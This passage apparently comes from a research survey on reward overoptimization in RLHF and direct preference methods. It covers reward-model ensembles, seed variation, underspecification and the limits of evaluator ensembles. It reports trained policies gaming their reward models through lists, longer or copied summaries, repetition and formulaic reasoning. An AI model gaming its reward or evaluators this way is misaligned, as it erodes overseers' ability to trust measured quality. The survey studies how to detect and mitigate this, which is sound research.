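During PPO, the team tracked how much the 44-million-parameter reward models disagreed about the policy's responses. When the policy optimized their average score, the variance started low and almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and rose to about 2.5 times its initial value. Under the uncertainty-weighted objective at λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20 percent with noisy labels and relatively little with clean ones.

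The five reward models were nearly interchangeable on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy was finding responses that some of them overrated and others did not, so at least some of the errors it exploited were specific to a seed. Disagreement can't reveal errors that all five models share, because if they all overrate a response by the same amount, the error adds no variance to their scores.

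Under best-of-n, neither conservative objective showed overoptimization up to 8.4 nats, but optimizing the average of the five reward models still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than for the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. Over this range, most of the decline therefore seems to come from errors that at least one of the five reward models did not make.

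PPO moves the policy much further, and there the conservative objectives alone reduced the decline in gold reward, while adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. The decline that remained without the penalty was presumably due in part to errors the five reward models shared, since they had the same pretrained network and the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalize better when their members also differ in pretraining seed. With the small penalty, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level even when the team extended training to 10,000 steps. This is limited reassurance, because a penalized policy can settle at a point where any gain in reward would be offset by the penalty for diverging further, and additional steps then don't test the reward model any harder.

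### An ensemble that shares almost all its weights

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of this with OPT, a second family of open models. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion, again with AlpacaFarm instructions and 25 percent label noise. Under plain PPO, gold reward averaged over three seeds showed the usual rise and fall.

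They asked whether an ensemble needs separate networks. They compared three full reward models with one network that had three output layers, taking the minimum score in both cases, and the two designs reached similar gold rewards. They used only three members because they understood the earlier work to have found no gain from a fourth or fifth, although Coste and colleagues describe a noticeable gap between three members and four.

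This makes it less clear that ensembles work by detecting seed-specific errors. Three output layers on a shared network can disagree far less than three separate reward models. If they protect the policy equally well, either most of the useful disagreement comes from the output layer, or taking the minimum score helps for some other reason. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic score acts as a regularizer, restraining the policy in general.

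The protection also depended on how long the reward models trained. The policy still overoptimized when each member of the full ensemble trained for one pass over the data instead of three, though one pass was enough for the shared network. Ensembles therefore remove the decline only with particular training recipes, and any estimate of seed-specific error based on ensembles may also depend on the recipe.

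### Four seeds of a whole pipeline

A developer who starts again usually changes more than one seed. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the Reddit summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, they ran the entire pipeline with four different seeds, each time fine-tuning a new starting policy, training a new reward model and running PPO again. GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries against human-written ones.

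Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs collapsed, ending at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. The judge preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. PPO still increased the reward it was trained to maximize. Both runs earned a higher total reward than the others, even after a KL penalty of 0.05 points per nat, or 4.25 points at 85 nats. Huang and colleagues report this kind of collapse only at the smallest model size.

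The smallest reward models were the weakest, agreeing with GPT-3.5 about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models agreed with it 73 and 77 percent of the time. Held-out accuracy did not predict that the seeds would diverge. For the 1-billion-parameter reward models, it was 62.8 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across seeds. On news articles, which the reward models had never trained on, the standard deviation was 1.3 points, and in one small group of news comparisons it was 14. This wider variation on unfamiliar data, despite similar held-out accuracy, is the pattern of underspecification. It was weaker in the largest reward models, whose overall spread was no wider on news than on Reddit posts.

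Huang and colleagues report final results instead of full curves, so the curves themselves may not have differed. All four runs at a given size had the same number of training episodes but reached different values of d, and the two bad runs may have gone further along a curve that all four shared. Plotting gold reward against d removes this difference. This is useful for studying the reward model but not for a developer who sets the number of steps in advance, because two runs with identical curves can still produce one good model and one useless one.

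Runs may also differ in how they exploit the reward model. In samples from the collapsed policies, Huang and colleagues found whole sentences run together without spaces. The PPO samples that Coste and colleagues print from training against a single reward model are instead long and repetitive. One answer to a question about the airport nearest Seattle repeatedly says that the airport is a major hub and a popular destination. The tasks' different length rules may explain the contrast. Coste and colleagues allowed 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for repetition. Huang and colleagues' summarization runs stopped at 53 tokens and penalized any summary that had not ended by then, so the policy could not exploit the reward model with long answers. Neither set of samples is large enough to establish whether two seeds of the same experiment lead to the same exploit.

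### Eight seeds over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used more seeds than any of these other studies and plotted each seed separately. They retrained over four rounds, each with a new reward model and fresh response pairs from the current policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models came from Pythia models with 70 million or 160 million. The study is not fully independent of the earlier one by Coste and colleagues, because it took the gold model and most settings from that study and Robert Kirk worked on both.

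In the first round, the average gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. In later rounds it stayed positive at high divergence if the policy restarted from its original weights each time. The first-round reward models were trained on preferences for only 1,000 instructions. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance, which may partly explain why the first collapse was so severe.

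The rounds also test the assumption in OpenAI's retraining formula that a and b stay constant from one reward model to the next. Here they changed, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, though by less in later rounds. Pooling all the preference data gave the best results, as expected with more training data. But the curves also improved when each reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

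The outcome after a collapse depended on where the next round started. When it continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved the average over seeds, but the most strongly overoptimized seeds did not recover. The average curve shows steady progress, and these failures are visible only in the separate plots for each seed.

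Their averaging method also makes the curve harder to interpret. They pooled the measurements from all seeds, sorted them into bins by KL divergence, and plotted the mean and standard deviation in each bin. Only the runs that reach high divergence contribute to the bins at the right-hand end of the curve, so the slope there can reflect a change in which runs are included as well as a change within any of them.

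*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 study of summarization, avoids part of this problem. The researchers interpolated each of three runs onto a common grid of divergences, then computed 95 percent confidence bands by bootstrapping (resampling the runs with replacement). With only three runs, a standard percentile band stretches from the lowest run to the highest, because one resample in 27, or 3.7 percent, consists of the lowest run three times, and the band cuts off only 2.5 percent at each end. The range of three independent runs contains the true median only 75 percent of the time.

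Evaluating one run precisely doesn't show whether other runs would give similar results. *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns faithful reasoning rather than overoptimization, reports a measure of behavioral dependence for three reinforcement learning runs under each of two reward objectives. Under one objective, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The second result had the opposite sign from the other two, although each was statistically significant against its own controls.

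### Separating the two kinds of variation

"Three seeds" or "eight seeds" can mean quite different things, depending on what the experimenters retrained:

| Experiment | Runs | What changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, policy seeds | 3 | The PPO run |
| Coste and colleagues, reward-model seeds | 5 | The reward model's output layer and data order |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 3 | Not specified |
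| Huang and colleagues | 4 | Starting policy, reward model and PPO run |
| Wolf and colleagues | 8, or 4 in one setting | Preference data, reward model and PPO run |

For the gold reward at a given divergence, the variation splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between reward models + average variance between policy runs on the same reward model

Estimating both requires several reward models with several policy runs on each. Coste and colleagues seem to have had this, with five reward models and three policy seeds, but they published averages and standard deviations without separating the variance between reward models from the variance between policy runs. Compute is one obstacle to doing this at scale. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, each seed took about 35 hours of training on one GPU and another 18 hours of scoring, or about 424 GPU-hours for eight seeds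 of a single configuration.

A smaller test would show whether the collapses depend on the reward model or occur at random. Huang and colleagues released the starting policy, reward model and final policy for every seed, so the test could train several new policies from the same starting policy against each of the four 1-billion-parameter reward models.

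## Twenty-five reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from one pretrained network, so their comparison left out any variation that pretraining introduces. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) had already suggested that this matters. It found that disagreement among the members of an ensemble was only weakly related to their errors, probably because the members came from a single language model and were too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested the idea by repeating the pretraining. Their reward models were almost equally accurate but often chose different responses. The policies trained against them still developed many of the same undesirable behaviors.

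### Fifteen pretrained networks

The team pretrained T5, a family of Google language models, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The pretraining seed set the initial weights. It also determined which sample of web text the network trained on, because no run got through the whole corpus, but the samples all came from the same distribution. The team then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

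Two of the tasks used human preference pairs, one on Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues and the other on Anthropic's conversations with a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy wrote news summaries, and the reward came from a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The classifier was trained on individually labeled examples instead of pairs.

Preference pairs don't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores on each prompt, so taking the median or minimum across reward models is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average toward zero.

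They used two evaluators. One was a still larger T5 reward model, XXL, trained on the same data as the rest. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on the reward data. They prompted PaLM 2 to compare each optimized response with one from the starting policy, showing it the pair in both orders and taking a majority vote over repeated answers.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

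The table shows held-out accuracy, its standard deviation across the 25 reward models, and how often two of the models picked the same response out of sixteen.

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy (%) | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
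| Helpful assistant, base | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Helpful assistant, large | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Helpful assistant, XL | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best response more than half the time in every row of the table. They still agreed far more often than the 6 percent expected from random picks. Accuracy on the factual task also varied little, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.2 points.

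The fine-tuning seed matters more in larger models. As model size increases, agreement falls between reward models that start from the same pretrained network, but stays roughly flat between those that start from different ones. At the XL size, even two copies of the same pretrained network, fine-tuned on the same data, chose different responses more than 40 percent of the time.

When reward models pick different responses, one pick isn't necessarily worse, because the top few of sixteen may be nearly tied. Eisenstein and colleagues checked this by scoring each reward model's picks with the others. On Reddit summaries at the XL size, choosing the best of 64 responses raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 points over a random response. The gain was 1.96 points when the same picks were scored by other models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when they were scored by models with a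 different pretraining. Across both preference tasks and all sizes, the gain measured by models with a different pretraining was 74 to 81 percent of the selecting model's own gain at the largest n.

So the reward models mostly gave one another's selected responses high scores but differed on which response scored highest. All these average scores were still rising at n = 64, which is only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy. With this little optimization, two runs can produce similar rising curves from largely different outputs. The gap between 1.96 and 1.68 suggests that shared pretraining leads reward models to score one another's selected responses too highly. Some of the remaining agreement could also be error, because all the models were trained on the same preference data.

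### Why validation accuracy misses the difference

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace such underspecification to the training procedure. The procedure doesn't favor any of the equally accurate models over the others, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one training produces.

They distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, a classifier of skin lesions may learn to look for the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. Every seed should then show the same defect, whereas defects caused by underspecification should differ from seed to seed.

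An earlier experiment on the language model BERT had nearly the same design as the one on reward models, and several researchers worked on both. They fine-tuned five copies of BERT, pretrained with different seeds, 20 times each to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 percent. It varied much more on tests designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows if it reuses the same words, and some of the variation was associated with the pretraining seed. Accuracy on the word-reuse test had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with standard accuracy, so picking the model with the best validation score would have been little better for that test than picking at random.

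Optimization makes a reward model's small blind spots matter much more. Suppose one response in a hundred has a flaw, and reward model A scores flawed responses above all others while reward model B scores them correctly. About 2 percent of validation pairs contain the flaw, so it can lower A's accuracy by at most two points. But 47 percent of the time, at least one of 64 sampled responses has the flaw, and A then selects a flawed response. Reinforcement learning can increase the effect further, because each update makes flawed responses more common in the next batch.

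Other work helps locate the source of these differences. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten output layers on the same frozen network with the same preference data. The ten still disagreed by more than constant offsets, because the score differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied. Some of this disagreement is probably due to unfinished training, since the output layers had only half a pass over the data. With the network frozen, the usual loss is convex in the output layer's weights, so longer training should bring the ten closer together.

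Differences from pretraining may be harder to remove. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer built with the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama model variations of "Freedom". More broadly, Llama-based models favor words about achievement and Gemma-based ones favor words about relationships, and the underlying language models show the same pattern. But changing the whole model family is a much bigger intervention than changing the seed.

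### Agreement during policy training

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per prompt from the current policy. They ranked the five with each reward model and computed the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower between reward models with different pretrainings.

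The penalty presumably helps because it keeps the policy near the kinds of responses that the reward models agree on. Some of the fall may occur because optimization tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and five similar summaries are hard to rank consistently even for reward models that favor the same qualities. This similarity can't explain the effect of pretraining, since both groups of reward models ranked the same summaries.

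The disagreement between reward models lowers the gold reward. The next table gives the average gold reward, as scored by T5-XXL, for assistant policies trained against base-size reward models. Each row uses a different penalty strength, and each ensemble averages the scores of its five members.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, different pretrainings |
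|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of seeds in the reward hardly matters with a strong penalty, but it makes a difference of more than a point and a half with a weak one. Seed-specific errors therefore explain much of the decline here, and those specific to a pretraining run explain more of it than those specific to a fine-tuning run. However, the values in the column for different pretrainings still peak and then fall. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic labels, whereas this study used human preferences.

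The rise and fall also recurred across sizes. For single reward models on the assistant task, the best penalty was 0.1 at the base size, 0.05 at large and 0.025 at XL, so larger reward models tolerated more optimization, as Gao and colleagues had found. The advantage of varied pretraining was less consistent. On Reddit summaries at the XL size, with the weakest penalty, the two kinds of averaging ensemble reached 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single reward model. These averages are given without their spread across seeds, and policies with the same penalty may have moved different distances from the start, so small differences mean little.

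The choice of evaluator also changed the curves. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization than T5-XXL, with win rates that fell as divergence grew. T5-XXL was trained on the same preferences as the reward models under test and probably shared some of their errors. An experimenter who used only T5-XXL could therefore find that several seeds agree on a late peak only because the evaluator shares the reward models' errors.

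### The exploits that recurred

The team also looked by hand for ways the trained policies had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five and measured each in policies trained against five large-size reward models with different pretrainings, and against the average of those five models.

On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After training, roughly 50 percent of the policies' responses were lists when the reward came from the ensemble or from three of its five members. On Reddit, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and this happened with every member of the ensemble.

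These exploits look more like structural failure than underspecification, though their sources differ. Labelers slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer or copied more, so every seed learned the same biases and optimization exaggerated them. Almost any reward for accuracy will favor a short factual summary, because it makes few claims that could be false. That would explain why ensembles helped little on this task, and why varying the pretraining seed hardly helped. The lists are harder to explain, since labelers showed no preference for the format itself. Perhaps the reward models associated it with another quality, such as thoroughness. The frequency of lists also varied by seed, with only three of the five single-model policies reaching 50 percent.

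Individual outputs therefore vary from seed to seed, while some kinds of exploit recur. The study can't establish how many exploits recur, because the team selected five conspicuous changes rather than sampling from all the errors that the policies exploited.

An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Strong optimization can move a policy to responses where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

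### How many independent evaluators an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into a formula. Suppose that each of J evaluators makes errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The error of their average score then has

variance = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of independent evaluators with the same variance would need only

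effective size = J / (1 + ρ · (J − 1))

members. If ρ is 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, or two.

They estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models from three model families, using responses from two small language models. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, so adding more reward models of the same sort would never raise the effective size above 1.8.

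The figure is uncertain because the researchers measured errors against another learned reward model rather than true quality. Random noise in this reference model's scores shifts all four measured errors together, which looks like a shared error and makes the effective size too low. Errors that the reference model shares with the four cancel out, which makes the effective size too high. The choice of reference model matters a lot on open-ended prompts, where the rankings of two such models had a correlation of −0.21.

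*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks with 100 human labels per item. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their combined judgments were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The experiment did not optimize anything against the judges, so their correlation could be even higher on responses that exploit them.

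A small effective size leaves little protection under selection. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average amount by which an ensemble overrates the best of K responses, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is at most

√(2 · σ² · log K / effective size)

The ceiling for a single evaluator at K = 32 is the same as the ceiling for an ensemble with an effective size of 1.5 at K = 32^1.5, or 181 responses. Four fully independent evaluators would not reach it until K exceeded a million. Ensembles still help somewhat. In a test on math problems, averaging five reward models instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining them reliably beat the plain average.

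Afrin and Shihab also prove that nothing calculated from the scores alone, including the members' disagreement, can identify a shared error. If every member overrates lists by two points, the scores are the same as if lists really were two points better. The conservative objectives that Coste and colleagues tried give no protection in that case, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that ensembling removes independent errors but not shared ones.

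Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed the problem in a setting with exact answers. They trained a policy on school math problems and rewarded it when language models judged its solutions correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found formulaic patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. When the researchers instead gave a single evaluator the correct answers to 1 percent of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

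## Direct preference methods: a similar curve without a separate reward model

In most of the experiments so far, the reward model stayed fixed during policy training, so a team could rerun the policy alone and see what changed. That isn't possible with direct preference methods, which train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and usually no newly generated responses. Quality still rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fits the curve fairly well. But the curve depends much more on policy size than OpenAI's did, and the best-known version comes from single runs.

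### How a policy learns from pairs alone

The methods start from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward r, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

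So every policy is optimal for some reward. The first term is the policy's implicit reward, which is positive for responses that have become more probable since training began and negative for those that have become less probable. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Training can therefore fit the implicit reward to the labelers' choices, as if it were a reward model, and this also trains the policy.

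For each pair, define the margin as

m = β · [log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))]

Training minimizes the average of g(m) over the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) differ in the function g:

| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
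| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which always decreases as the margin widens. SLiC's loss stops decreasing once the margin reaches one, and IPO's loss increases if the margin overshoots its target. A small β lets the policy change much more. Reaching a margin of one means raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's by a factor of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) at β = 0.1, and by e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01.

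The policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so a new seed changes both, and nobody can separate their contributions to the variation between runs. The seed also controls less than it does in PPO because the policy generates no responses during training, which leaves little to randomize except the order of the preference pairs.

### Sixty-three settings, one run each

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained each size with all three losses at seven values of β, for a total of 63 settings, and each run made one pass over the data. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and they used the win rate in place of gold reward. They also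 evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. The team found the same pattern with DPO and SLiC when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's assistant conversations. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this rise and fall as common among direct methods.

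Rafailov and colleagues did not repeat any of these settings with another seed. They state in their conference checklist that they lacked the budget and used their compute to cover more settings. As in 2022, the evidence for repeatability is indirect. A large seed effect would scatter the seven policies on each curve of final results, but a small one would not be visible, because a win rate near 50 percent on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points.

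### What the fit can distinguish

The team fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, did about as well as the formula.

OpenAI's best-of-n formula is also quadratic in d, apart from a constant. The data therefore don't distinguish between the two 2022 formulas, even though the formulas differ in how gold reward declines far from the start. The comparison does support using d as the horizontal axis, because the fit is much better when quality can rise in proportion to d early on.

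Other x-axes work too. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting policy's responses instead of the optimized policy's, and saw a similar hump. *RePO* (2025) fits the 2022 formula with the average implicit reward margin in place of d. A formula with two adjustable coefficients can apparently fit many hump-shaped curves, so a good fit is weak evidence that the same process produced them. These coefficients also can't be compared with OpenAI's, because a win rate, unlike a reward score, can't exceed 100 percent.

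### Early peaks and uninformative accuracy

With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse as divergence kept growing. At 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. A developer who trained for the usual full pass would have continued well past the best policy.

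These early peaks are also relevant to a dispute about whether direct methods overoptimize at all. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes the decline in these methods to overfitting the training data, which it distinguishes from exploiting a reward model. But simple memorization is unlikely to cause a decline that begins in the first pass, before the policy has seen any pair twice. The distinction is stronger as a matter of definition, because the implicit reward in direct methods changes with every update and so gives the policy no fixed proxy to exploit.

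IPO generally kept the policy closer to its start than the other two losses did at the same β. It was also less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. This fits the IPO loss, which penalizes overshooting. But IPO can still overoptimize. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used it on four datasets and found a rise and fall on all of them.

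A policy's accuracy, meaning how often its implicit reward ranked a pair correctly, did not indicate where the policy lay on its curve. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no such correlation among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative. Tang and colleagues likewise found little correlation between how accurately a policy classified pairs and the quality of its output.

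The policies may also have differed in what they exploited. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone explained far more of the variation in implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter models than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only weakness.

### Why policy size matters here

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policies moved much further from their starting point than the larger ones, reached lower win rates and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies were the least prone to it. OpenAI's 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies, by contrast, peaked at almost the same divergence as each other. The two studies cover nearly the same range of model sizes, so that range can't explain why their results differ.

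The most likely explanation is that the two experiments varied different things. OpenAI changed the policy's size and kept the reward model fixed. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO ties the size of the policy to the size of its implicit reward model. A smaller policy therefore also has a smaller reward model, and OpenAI had found that smaller reward models lead to earlier and lower peaks. This explanation fits the PPO experiments by Huang and colleagues, who shrank the policy and the reward model together and saw runs collapse only at the smallest size.

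Online DPO allows the sizes of the policy and the judge to be varied separately. The current policy generates pairs of responses, a separate judge picks the winner of each pair, and the policy is trained on the results with the DPO loss. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used this method for story writing, with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge, whose verdicts were converted into Elo ratings.

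When the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the larger policies peaked earlier. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of training, around step 460, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and had the highest peak. With a judge of the same size that answered without reasoning, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies kept improving until near the end of training.

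With the judge held fixed, a larger policy declined either sooner or not noticeably sooner, whereas with offline DPO the smallest policy declined first. We would expect this difference if the offline effect came from the size of the implicit reward model. Larger judges also helped, especially those that answered without reasoning, and the gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy.

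These peaks are measured in training steps, so the comparison is incomplete. An 8-billion-parameter policy might move further per step but peak at the same divergence as the others, as OpenAI's policies did. Raychev and colleagues have divergence figures, but earlier processing had smoothed at least some of them, and they decline to draw quantitative conclusions from any. They also ran only one trajectory per setting.

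Other differences between the 2022 and 2024 experiments could contribute. Part of the evidence for the 2024 size effect comes from comparing policies at equal β, and a policy that moves further from the reference model at the same β can look worse even if its curve is the same. PPO also scores new responses from the current policy during training, which offline DPO does not do.

Even at a fixed policy size, the source of the responses can change the height of the curve without changing its shape. Tang and colleagues gave online and offline IPO the same loss and the same original preference data, which they also used to train the online version's judge. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at equal divergence. Larger policies did not close the gap.

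The size explanation could be tested more cleanly offline. Fisch and colleagues train a policy so that its implicit reward differences match those of an explicit reward model, which can be of any size. An experimenter could therefore vary the policy's size while keeping the reward model fixed, or the reverse. Their experiments used one model size throughout.

### Studies that repeated runs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, provide the best evidence of how whole curves vary between seeds. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models for two passes over Reddit summaries, at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. They plot win rate and divergence over training, averaged across three seeds, with the standard error.

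At the weakest penalty, DPO and most of the existing alternatives again declined, after peaking 30 to 40 percent of the way through the data. The early peak has now recurred with another model family and evaluator, and it still appears after averaging over seeds. Three seeds are too few to show how much the peak's position varies.

Their remedy weights each pair by how probable the two responses are under the current policy compared with the starting policy. As the policy drifts away from the responses in the data, the weights and the updates shrink. With β = 0.01, training settled at d of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and the win rate did not fall. This suggests that much of the usual decline comes from continued training on pairs that no longer resemble the policy's output.

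Most other seed studies report only final scores:

- On Anthropic's assistant conversations, Nguyen and colleagues report that DPO's win rate under GPT-4 was 71.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds. An alternative called χPO varied by 1.4 points.
- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds for DPO and a variant of it. The base model's weights were the same each time.
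- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that DPO raised one score by 0.089 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The task was training a language model to put its own internal activity into words.

These small spreads come mostly from runs that trained successfully, and a final score doesn't show when the peak occurred. The 0.6-point figure also understates the uncertainty in DPO's win rate, because judging one response to each of 256 prompts already gives a standard error of nearly three points.

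Ratings can fluctuate sharply within a single online DPO run. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge led one trained with the off-the-shelf version by 577 Elo points to 414 at step 450, but trailed it by 501 to 542 ten steps later. Some of this is presumably noise in the ratings, and anyone reading a peak off such a curve should allow for it. A highly rated policy can also produce very uniform outputs. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. Without a second run, we can't tell whether another seed would have led to the same line.

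### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss constraining only the margin between the two responses in a pair, not their individual probabilities. The margin stays the same if both responses become less probable by the same factor. The probability they lose must then shift to other responses, and every prompt has countless possible responses that appear in no pair.

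They state this as a proposition, adapted from earlier work by Joey Hejna and colleagues. Suppose that the log probabilities of the responses in the data can be changed without changing any margin, and that every prompt has at least one response outside the data. Then the loss has infinitely many minima that assign probability to unseen responses.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. The data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A, and no pair includes C. The contradiction matters because DPO's loss would otherwise have no minimum, since a wider margin would always lower it. Suppose the starting policy gives each response a probability of one third. The two labels then contribute

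log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m))

which is smallest at m = 0, where A and B are equally probable. The probability of C doesn't enter at all:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
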